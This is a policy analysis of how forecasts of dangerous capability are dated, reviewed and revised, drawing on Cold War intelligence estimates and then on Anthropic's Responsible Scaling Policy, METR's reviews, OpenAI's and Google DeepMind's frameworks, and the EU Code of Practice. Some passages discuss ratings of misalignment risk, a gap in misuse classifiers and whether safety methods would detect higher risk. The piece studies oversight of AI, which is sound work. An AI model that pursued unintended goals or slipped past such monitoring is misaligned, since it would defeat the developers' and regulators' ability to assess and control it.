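In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that the United States had repeatedly underestimated Soviet forces. His evidence included data on the accuracy of past intelligence predictions, according to the Arms Control Association. A reply in The New York Review of Books argued that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the official worst case over the previous 20 years.

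Garthoff's figures support Wohlstetter on intercontinental missiles in the 1960s. The actual number exceeded the top of the range in all four of the table's forecasts from 1963 to 1966. The figures for the 1950s give the reply some support, because the agencies projected 700–800 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 configured as tankers. A tally can support either side, depending on which weapons and years it includes and whether it scores the middle or the top of each range.

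It can also suggest the wrong correction. Anyone who responded to Wohlstetter's argument by raising every forecast would have made the next decade's overestimates worse. An AI company would be safer finding out which assumption caused a run of errors than shifting all its forecast dates by the average error.

Scoring every National Intelligence Estimate would be harder still. A CIA author once tried to calculate how often the estimates were right overall and found it impossible, partly because nearly 20 years of them contained at least 25,000 separate judgements.

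### Team B

In the mid-1970s, members of a presidential advisory board complained that the yearly estimates were too complacent. The CIA's director, George Bush, agreed in 1976 to let outsiders use the same secret information to write a competing assessment. The group that examined Soviet objectives became known as Team B. Its sponsors wanted members more sceptical of Soviet intentions than the official analysts were.

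Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also expected a mobile missile-defence system that the Soviet Union never deployed. It dismissed the idea that economic problems might restrain Soviet military spending, although growth in that spending had just slowed. The CIA missed the slowdown too, and its analysts did not find until 1982 that spending had grown by about 2% a year since 1976, rather than the 4–5% they had estimated.

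The introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. It says Team B exposed faults including mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Garthoff finds that the exercise had little direct effect on the estimates and that nearly all its criticisms were wrong. But he also blames mirror-imaging for several of the agencies' errors. Team B seems to have been right about this weakness but to have made an equally doubtful assumption itself, that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

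An AI company that asks outsiders to challenge its forecasts should therefore choose people who disagree with one another as well as with its staff, and score their forecasts alongside its own.

### Iran in 2005 and 2007

In May 2005 the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged, again with high confidence, that it had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. If the later judgement was right, Iran had stopped more than a year before the earlier one. The agencies changed their assessment because they had learned new information about past events, and a review in 2006 without that information would probably have repeated the 2005 judgement.

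The NIC decided to write a new estimate in late 2006, partly because some of its information was several years old. Congress also passed a law requiring one by early 2007, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). A nearly final draft in June 2007 broadly confirmed the 2005 judgement. But significant new intelligence had begun to arrive, and the NIC stopped to check it, including whether Iran had planted it. The agency heads approved the revised estimate on 27 November.

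If the NIC had met the original deadline, it would probably have reissued the old judgement and then had to withdraw it within months. A forecast reissued on schedule can look newly confirmed even when important evidence is still missing.

The public summary ended with a table that set the 2005 and 2007 judgements side by side. This made the changes easy to find, but the summary did not describe the new intelligence behind them. The table also compared different milestones. The 2005 judgement was about when Iran might make a nuclear weapon, while the 2007 judgement was about when it could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

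The summary opened with the halt, and public debate focused on that sentence. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" did not include Iran's declared civilian enrichment of uranium. Yet enrichment would determine how soon Iran could have a weapon, and the agencies had hardly changed their forecast for it. They still thought Iran would probably be able to produce enough material for one between 2010 and 2015. President Bush said afterwards that support for new sanctions had weakened.

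Treverton explains that the agencies put the halt first because they thought it was important, and that this also followed Directive 203's rule on drawing attention to changes. They had written for officials who knew the subject, but the president decided within days to publish the main judgements. Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran* records that the intelligence director, Mike McConnell, told senators in February 2008 that he would change how the estimate described Iran's programme. The conclusion itself held up, and senior officials repeated it through early 2012.

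A company that revises a forecast should also say, alongside the revision, which related forecasts have not changed. If it predicts a later date for a model completing a whole biological task but keeps its date for a model giving dangerous help with one step, readers need to know both.

### The duty to explain a change

ODNI first issued Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced it with a new version in 2015. The directive requires analysts to say whether a major judgement is new, matches earlier published analysis or differs from it. They should explain how new information or different reasoning led to the judgement, and avoid boilerplate. Under such a rule, the 1964 Soviet estimate would have had to explain why it now forecast the same number of missiles a year later.

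The rule is weaker for publications that appear regularly, which must note changes but need not confirm that a judgement has stayed the same. That makes sense for a daily crisis report, but when a yearly forecast repeats a judgement without comment, as the 2012 passage on Iran did, readers can't tell whether anyone reconsidered it.

There is little public evidence on how well analysts comply. Congress required evaluations of their work in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, as the National Intelligence University recounts. Directive 203 tells each agency to evaluate its own products and report to ODNI every year. ODNI also conducts reviews and reports its findings to Congress, but the directive does not require anyone to publish the results. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) criticises the scale that evaluators use,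 so even published scores might be hard to interpret. In at least one clear case, the Iran estimate, the agencies complied and many readers still misunderstood what had changed.

### What AI capability forecasts share

The cover note to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) banned copying the estimate or telling unauthorised people that it existed. The estimate forecast 400–700 missiles, and because of the ban, few outsiders could challenge its assumption about deterrence. AI companies also hold test results that outsiders cannot see. But a company has no intelligence sources to protect, and it can usually publish a date and its main assumptions without revealing how to do anything dangerous.

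Opponents can also react to a forecast. Garthoff argues that American estimates influenced American weapons programmes, which in turn influenced what the Soviet Union built, and that the analysts rarely took this into account. AI forecasts have a similar problem when they affect spending or policy. If one company announces that a capability is a year away, its rivals may invest more and bring the date forward, or a government may restrict computing power and delay it. A forecast should therefore state what spending and policy it assumes.

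Some outcomes remain unknown. Kent distinguished facts that someone knows but the analyst doesn't, such as the number of Soviet bombers, from things nobody knows yet, such as a decision a government has not made. Whether Soviet leaders ever believed they could win a nuclear war is still not fully settled. It may be just as hard to learn whether an AI safeguard prevented an attack, because the person it discouraged is unlikely to say so. Forecasts of a model's capabilities are easier to check, as long as the company runs the agreed test on schedule and publishes the result.

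## What AI companies' frameworks date and what they leave open

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to test its Claude models for dangerous capabilities every three months. By July 2026 it had published nine versions of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic now reports on its models' risks at least every six months and sets target dates for building safeguards. But the policy sets no date for reissuing a forecast of when the models will reach a capability threshold.

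### From three months to six

The first version also required Anthropic to design its tests with a safety buffer, so that they would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level in *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). That buffer lasts almost ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic has used as an example, and less than five months if it grows 81-fold a year.

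In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy. According to Anthropic (2026), it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and had used the extra days to get better performance out of its models. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. Leaving these out can make a model look safer than it is, so the company had good reason to want more time.

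The three-day delay probably made no difference to safety, and a short grace period would have covered it, but Anthropic doubled the interval to six months. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Whether the longer interval was a good trade depends on how fast models improve. METR's measure of task length grew by about 70% every six months at the pace before 2024, but more than tripled in that time at the pace of early 2026.

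Anthropic could not measure the sixfold buffer with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. It saw little danger in this while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

Version 2, in October 2024, dropped the number and called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's test results. This forecasting duty was modest but regular, and the next tests could show whether the estimates were accurate.

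Version 2 also kept a trigger that did not depend on the calendar. Anthropic had to run a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made after the main training. At ninefold growth a year, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. At 81-fold growth a year, it takes 3.8 months, so the compute trigger comes first. Such a trigger shortens the review interval when progress speeds up, without anyone having to decide whether a piece of news is important enough to justify a review.

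### Reports on present risk

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's RSP replaced the testing schedule with a publishing schedule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, what safeguards they have and how much risk remains. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how version 3 also ended the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

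Since version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, each report describes Anthropic's models and activities as of a *coverage date* up to 30 days before publication. The company wanted to avoid having to add very recent changes at short notice. As a result, the information in a report can be seven months old by the time the next one comes out.

Two events require an off-cycle update. One is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The other is the discovery that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from *misalignment*, meaning that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when the company reaches that conclusion, so a slow decision delays publication.

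Anthropic has to publish an update when it has a more capable or riskier model, but a changed forecast alone does not require one. If evidence like the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss convinced Anthropic that a dangerous capability would arrive a year earlier than expected, it would not have to publish an update until it had such a model.

The scheduled reports also don't have to estimate when a model will cross a threshold, though they must include plans for monitoring and reducing risks over time. A company can therefore reassess present risk on schedule while its forecast of future capability goes out of date. In the 18-month example, a report in month six could accurately call the present risk low and leave out that the dangerous capability was now expected six months earlier.

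Anthropic has kept to the publication schedule so far. It published the first Risk Report on 24 February 2026 and the second on 14 August, 171 days later and ten days before the six-month limit. The second report had a coverage date of 15 July, so Anthropic used all 30 days it was allowed between that date and publication. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

In its second report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also revised its earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types, after finding that its *classifiers*, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, had had a gap for 11 months. That is longer than the six-month reporting period, so regular reports don't guarantee that anyone will find such a fault quickly,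 but they did give Anthropic a set occasion to disclose it and correct the rating.

### What outside reviewers found, and when

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) published the review on 8 May, 73 days after the report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

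METR published its first review of the August report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

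METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low. It based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A low rating that depends on limited capabilities is valid only while those limits last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR's review covered the models that existed 97 days before it appeared. Readers in October needed to know whether the capabilities were still limited, and how long Anthropic expected them to stay that way.

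Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and has redactions serious enough to stop outsiders from judging its conclusions. It then asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, can also request a review, but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The timing of a mandatory review therefore depends heavily on when Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the research threshold.

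### The forecast inside the research threshold

Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has sped up dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
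- That progress is also at least twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

The word "expects" allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met based on a prediction about models it has not built. The comparison also requires estimating how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe once researchers use AI every day.

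Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so effective compute normally grows ninefold. Two years of that growth is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so the rate has doubled when effective compute grows 81-fold in one year. In general, if effective compute normally grows *b*-fold a year and actually grows *g*-fold, the speed-up is log *g* divided by log *b*.

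A small change in the baseline can therefore decide the result. Suppose effective compute grows 36-fold in a year.

| Baseline growth in a year | Growth needed for a doubling | Speed-up at 36-fold growth | Has progress doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 16-fold | 2.6 | Yes |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.0 | Yes, just |
| 9-fold | 81-fold | 1.6 | No |

The evidence about the company's models is the same in every row, so someone who wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could argue for a higher baseline without disputing any test results.

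Anthropic has changed the baseline since February 2026. Version 3.0 used the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024, but ordinary progress in 2025 was already close to double the earlier pace because of the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024. Version 3.4 compares current progress with the fastest earlier period, which makes the company less likely to attribute a speed-up to automated research when it has other causes. The change also raises the threshold, and somebody has to decide when AI's help became "significant". If the comparison period includes months when AI was already speeding up the research, the baseline will be too high.

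Version 3.4 also settled how to treat a case where AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose research without AI's help would have slowed from ninefold to threefold growth a year, but AI keeps it at ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and steady progress may continue without speeding up. The reasoning is sound for that purpose, but the rule could hide a growing dependence on AI until whatever was slowing the research stopped doing so.

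METR tried to measure the speed-up from August to October 2026, with access to Anthropic's internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis found the company's capabilities index had risen at about 1.9 times its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Uncertainty in the models' scores alone gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for part of the baseline period, which may have made the later rise look larger.

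Those ranges are too wide to show whether AI was speeding up the company's research by more or less than a factor of two. In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report said the speedup had not yet reached that level. The private version put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of this.

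On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published a technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models".

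Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic in effect revised a forecast between scheduled reports, although no schedule required it to. The policy also leaves unclear whether the announcement triggers a mandatory outside review. It requires that review for reports on *models* that have crossed the threshold, and the company had said that its newest released model had not.

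### Target dates for safeguards

Anthropic publishes target dates for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it started in February 2026. Each target date is in effect a forecast of how long a safeguard will take to put in place. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording and date of goals that the company has finished or changed, so outsiders can compare the original goals with what happened.

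| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start long-range security projects | 1 April 2026 | Logged as done on 2 April |
| List the parts and costs of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly achieved |
| Check that training follows Claude's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, retired on 19 October |
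| Find ways round the company's biological-weapons filters as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic finished the last goal nearly three months early, although it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Its automated system matched or beat the best outside tester in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, compared with weeks to months for the outside testing programme. The company was "highly confident" about the data report, which it also finished early. Five results are too few to judge its forecasts of lead times, especially since Anthropic chose the goals and mostly graded itself. With more results, and percentages in place of phrases like "moderate confidence", outsiders could start to see whether the company tends to be too optimistic.

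The four-and-a-half-month delay to the secure research environment is easy to trace. Ten days before the original deadline, Anthropic announced that it was moving staff to broader security improvements it thought would do more good. It also said it now doubted whether isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. When it graded the goal in October, it acknowledged it had not focused on physical security, which was part of the plan.

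The constitution goal ended less clearly. The company had checked a sample of its training data and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running the check routinely. It had also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date and promised to explain its thinking later, but gave no date.

The Roadmap also includes a capability forecast. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. This links a capability date to safeguard dates, as a working checkpoint should. But the forecast gives no probability and no later date by which the company thinks the capability is likely, and nothing requires anyone to reissue it.

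On 19 October, the page listed goals updated that day next to a description of "today's capabilities" dated 22 February. Staff had logged 12 updates to the Roadmap's goals since April, but the description still listed the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models as very low, though the August Risk Report had raised its rating of misalignment risk to low.

The Roadmap also did not cover every safeguard that mattered. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would hold back its newest model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it. Anthropic's classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Six weeks before the announcement, the public Roadmap had listed no target date for improving them.

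Delaying the model protected the public when the safeguard was late, though Amodei acknowledged that the delay had downsides. He said the company could extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The model therefore has something close to a checkpoint, with a date and a consequence, but the company has not published a standard for the improved classifiers to meet.

### Frameworks that follow releases and alerts

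OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties the timing of safeguards more to model capabilities than to calendar dates. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

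OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release. When a company releases models often, this can produce more reports than a six-month schedule would. But a company can use a model heavily before releasing it. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. Under a rule tied to releases, outsiders would have had to wait for a report until Anthropic released that model or a successor.

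In November 2026, OpenAI tightened its internal checks with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which introduced safety cases, or evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI also began requiring one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. These reviews cover the period that release reports miss, but they happen when a model is ready to move, not on a date fixed in advance. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that a separate framework, which explains how OpenAI meets new laws, is reviewed at least every 12 months.

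Google DeepMind ties its early warnings to expected progress. In the first version of its framework, published in May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The alert thresholds in its 2026 framework work more like Anthropic's old buffer, except that Google DeepMind can adjust them when it expects faster progress.

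| Arrangement | How often | What brings it forward | Forecast of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests under version 2 | After six months of improvements | A fourfold rise in effective compute | Informal estimates with the tests |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every 3–6 months | A more capable release or a riskier internal model | Only through the research threshold |
| Anthropic's Roadmap | A target date for each goal | No set trigger | "As soon as early 2027", with no date for revising it |
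| Outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | About once a year | No set trigger | None |
| OpenAI's published findings | With each frontier release | An earlier release | An aim of the 2023 framework |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Between full assessments | Faster progress | Built into the level of the alert |

Meta and xAI have made looser promises. Meta's framework of February 2025 relied on periodic exercises to work out how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and "periodic" can mean almost any interval. xAI published a draft framework the same month and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

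Companies that review models only when the models are ready for release or staff use will struggle most with duties that start earlier. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models that reach its Critical level. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and OpenAI first learns from a test that a model has reached that level, it would have to restrict or stop development for most of a year. To avoid that, it would need to predict at least nine months ahead that the model would reach the level. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, aimed to forecast catastrophic risks as well as track them, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

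## Forecast and review dates in AI law and codes

OpenAI once aimed to forecast catastrophic risks, and the EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to make forecasts. Their estimates of when they will exceed their highest systemic risk tier can be ranges of dates or sets of probabilities, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks but don't mention forecasting dates.

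The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

### How the Code's dates fit together

A company puts its estimate in the safety framework that the Code requires, and finishes the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model. Within five business days of finishing it, the company gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must later revisit its work at different times.

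| What the company revisits | When | How far ahead it must look |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of when it will exceed its highest tier | As needed to keep the framework up to date | As far as the next tier |
| The framework as a whole | Every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner on certain grounds | 12 months |
| The report on each of its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions, or when its case for accepting the risk is seriously weakened | Six months |

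The grounds for an early framework assessment include serious incidents, near misses and signs that a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. Moving a forecast date six months closer might count, but the company decides whether it does.

In its report on a model, called a Model Report, the company must describe in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would fail. It must update the report if one of them occurs. For example, the company could name a particular test score, and the AI Office could later check whether the model had reached it.

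Suppose the company in the 18-month example releases a model in month zero. In month four, test results suggest that the next tier is only eight months away, in month 12. The Code sets no deadline for changing the estimate in response.

The next fixed date is month six, when the company must give the AI Office an updated Model Report. The report must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ, and what new safeguards it intends to add. An honest report would mention the tier the company expects to cross in month 12.

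But the company can skip this update if the released model hasn't changed since the last report. That exception makes sense for a report on present risk, since the AI Office would learn little from repeated tests of the same model, but less sense for the forecast, which can change because of a model still in training. If the company skips the update and sees no grounds for an early assessment, the next fixed date is month 12. A safeguard that takes nine months to prepare, if started then, would be ready in month 21, nine months late.

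### What happens when a forecast is wrong

In that case, the Code would still protect the public, as long as the company followed it. A company may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also act if the risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon" unacceptable, so a forecast that a model is about to cross that line has some legal weight. The European Commission doesn't define "soon", however, so a company that needs nine months to prepare a safeguard could argue that a tier it expects to reach in eight months doesn't yet count.

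The Code sets no consequence for a wrong forecast in itself. A company that expected to reach the tier in 18 months and reached it in nine doesn't have to publish the error, explain it or change its forecasting method. It may have to delay the new model while it finishes the safeguard, which could be expensive. That gives it a reason to forecast well, but only if it expects to find the risk unacceptable without the safeguard.

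The Code comes closest to scoring forecasts in its rules on safety margins. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin for uncertainty and consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A company whose models had repeatedly reached tiers earlier than forecast could hardly justify a small margin. But the rule refers to risk assessments, and a company could reasonably read it as excluding forecasts of dates.

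The Code also recognises that information companies submit about future developments is "subject to change". If the AI Office treated each forecast as a promise, companies would have good reason not to give candid ones. Fining them for every miss would also encourage them to give ranges so wide that they would rarely be wrong, such as "between three and 60 months", which would be of little use to anyone planning a safeguard. Requiring a company to explain each miss would carry less of that risk.

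The AI Office also needs someone who knows enough to question the forecasts. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. They asked the Commission to set up a foresight unit and expand the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

### Filling in a timeline estimate

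METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a form for the estimate, with blanks for the probability of exceeding the current highest tier within a stated number of months and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A company then adds its justification, assumptions and main uncertainties.

METR's sample defines one cyberattack tier as the point where a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Suppose a company's best model can manage two-hour challenges, so it needs two more doublings to reach eight hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the rate on METR's mostly software-based measure in early 2026, the model will reach the tier in about seven months. At the pre-2024 rate of 7.6 months per doubling, it will take about 15 months.

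The company might fill in the form like this:

| Part of the form | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding the current tier within 12 months | 60% |
| 10th percentile | 6 months |
| 50th percentile | 10 months |
| 90th percentile | 20 months |
| Justification | Two more doublings needed, at 3.6 to 7.6 months each |
| Assumptions | Hacking ability grows as fast as other software skills; the computing budget stays the same |
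| Uncertainties | A new training method could cause a jump; real targets may be harder than the test |

If a safeguard takes nine months, a company that starts today would finish one month before the forecast's median of ten months. But the 10th percentile is six months, so a company that wants a 90% chance of being ready in time is already three months behind. It would have to find a faster safeguard or plan to hold the model back.

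METR's form has no line for how long the safeguard takes or for the previous estimate. Adding both lines would let the AI Office see whether the company still had time to act and how far the date had moved.

An earlier sample from METR connects the forecast more directly to a duty. At each development milestone, the company asks whether it can reasonably foresee the model reaching a higher tier before the next assessment. If so, it prepares the safeguards first, and pauses development for more tests if necessary. METR's recommended milestones include every doubling of effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the company would make this assessment about every 3.8 months, and more often if growth speeds up.

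Looking only as far as the next assessment works well for a safeguard that takes a few weeks to put in place. If the safeguard takes nine months, a company that plans this way will usually start too late. It would have to look at least nine months ahead at every milestone.

### Pooling companies' forecasts

In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code, met to discuss how to make these forecasts. The AI Office chairs the group, which aims to apply the Code consistently. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view and updating it regularly.

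Companies could be more honest in their forecasts if their figures were anonymous. A company that privately expects a dangerous capability within a year may not want investors, rivals or regulators to know. But outsiders would not be able to tell which company had been wrong. The AI Office could address this by keeping a record of which company made each forecast and scoring each company privately.

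To pool their forecasts, the companies would also have to estimate when they will reach a common threshold, though they could keep their own tiers for other purposes. Under the Code, each company estimates when it will pass its own highest tier, and companies define their tiers differently. If one expects to reach its second tier in six months and another expects to reach its third in 18 months, the average of 12 months is not a forecast of either event.

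How to combine the companies' numbers depends on the question. Suppose five companies each see a 20% chance of reaching a common threshold within a year. The average, 20%, is a fair summary of how close a typical company thinks it is. But the public is exposed as soon as the first company reaches the threshold. If the five outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one company would reach it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Because companies use similar methods and copy one another's advances, the actual chance is probably between 20% and 67%. An official planning defences against a biological attack should ask for the chance that at least one company will reach the threshold, as well as the average.

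When the Taskforce met again on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies can assess risk using data on how people use released models, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). This is relevant to forecasting because the Code requires companies to make their best efforts, after release, to collect information for their timeline estimates. CADE's account does not mention a decision on pooled forecasts.

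### What companies publish

The public can't see most of this, because the Code lets a company publish a summary of its framework and leave out sensitive commercial information, which could include the date it expects its next big advance.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's public summary for the EU and the framework that California law requires. It gives no timeline estimates. OpenAI may have included them in the full framework, which the AI Office receives, but outsiders can't check any such estimates or compare them with what happens.

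The framework also doesn't say which tier OpenAI's models have reached, so readers don't know which tier comes next. It describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and calls the company's approach exploratory. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, and a company can't forecast when it will cross a tier it hasn't defined.

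OpenAI's six-month rule is looser than the Code's. The Code calls for an updated Model Report every six months unless an exception applies, while OpenAI says it will "determine whether to update" the report on the same schedule. One of the Code's exceptions applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access are all unchanged. OpenAI's version applies if capabilities have not "materially changed". A model that had gained access to new tools but no new capabilities might therefore need an updated report under the Code but not under OpenAI's wording, although OpenAI does promise an update if changes in use materially increase risk.

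OpenAI also publishes a log of material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. Readers know from this deadline and the yearly review when to expect news of the policy, but not when the company will reconsider how soon its models may become dangerous.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies and found many commitments too vague to check whether the company had kept them. The median company could triple its score by copying the best existing practice in every area, but it would still reach only 54%.

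### A compute threshold as a standing prediction

The safety chapter is meant for the most advanced models. The AI Act identifies these by the computation used to train them, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this category.

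A fixed threshold for the number of operations rests on a forecast about which models will be dangerous. When lawmakers chose 10²⁵, they were in effect predicting that models above that threshold would be the ones worth watching for as long as it stood.

The prediction behind a computing-power threshold can fail in two ways. As training budgets grow, more models that are far behind the frontier exceed the threshold. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, and some of those will fall below it.

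The right correction depends on the threshold's purpose. Suppose training budgets triple and algorithms improve threefold each year, as in Anthropic's example of ninefold growth in effective compute.

| Purpose of the threshold | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch any model as capable as the first ones above the line | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
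| Catch only models at the frontier | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

After three years, the two thresholds are 729 times apart, and the original number suits neither purpose. Before using new data to update the threshold, a regulator therefore has to decide whether a model stops being a concern once better ones exist.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the threshold to rise as the most advanced models improved. They had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They also pointed out that the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. If the AI Office had to supervise hundreds of models, it would have less time for the few most likely to do something new.

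A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when a rival releases a better one. The case for not restricting it is stronger if people can already download an equally capable model, since restricting one more would achieve little. The Code applies this reasoning to security by exempting a model from its rules against theft if a more capable one is publicly available for download.

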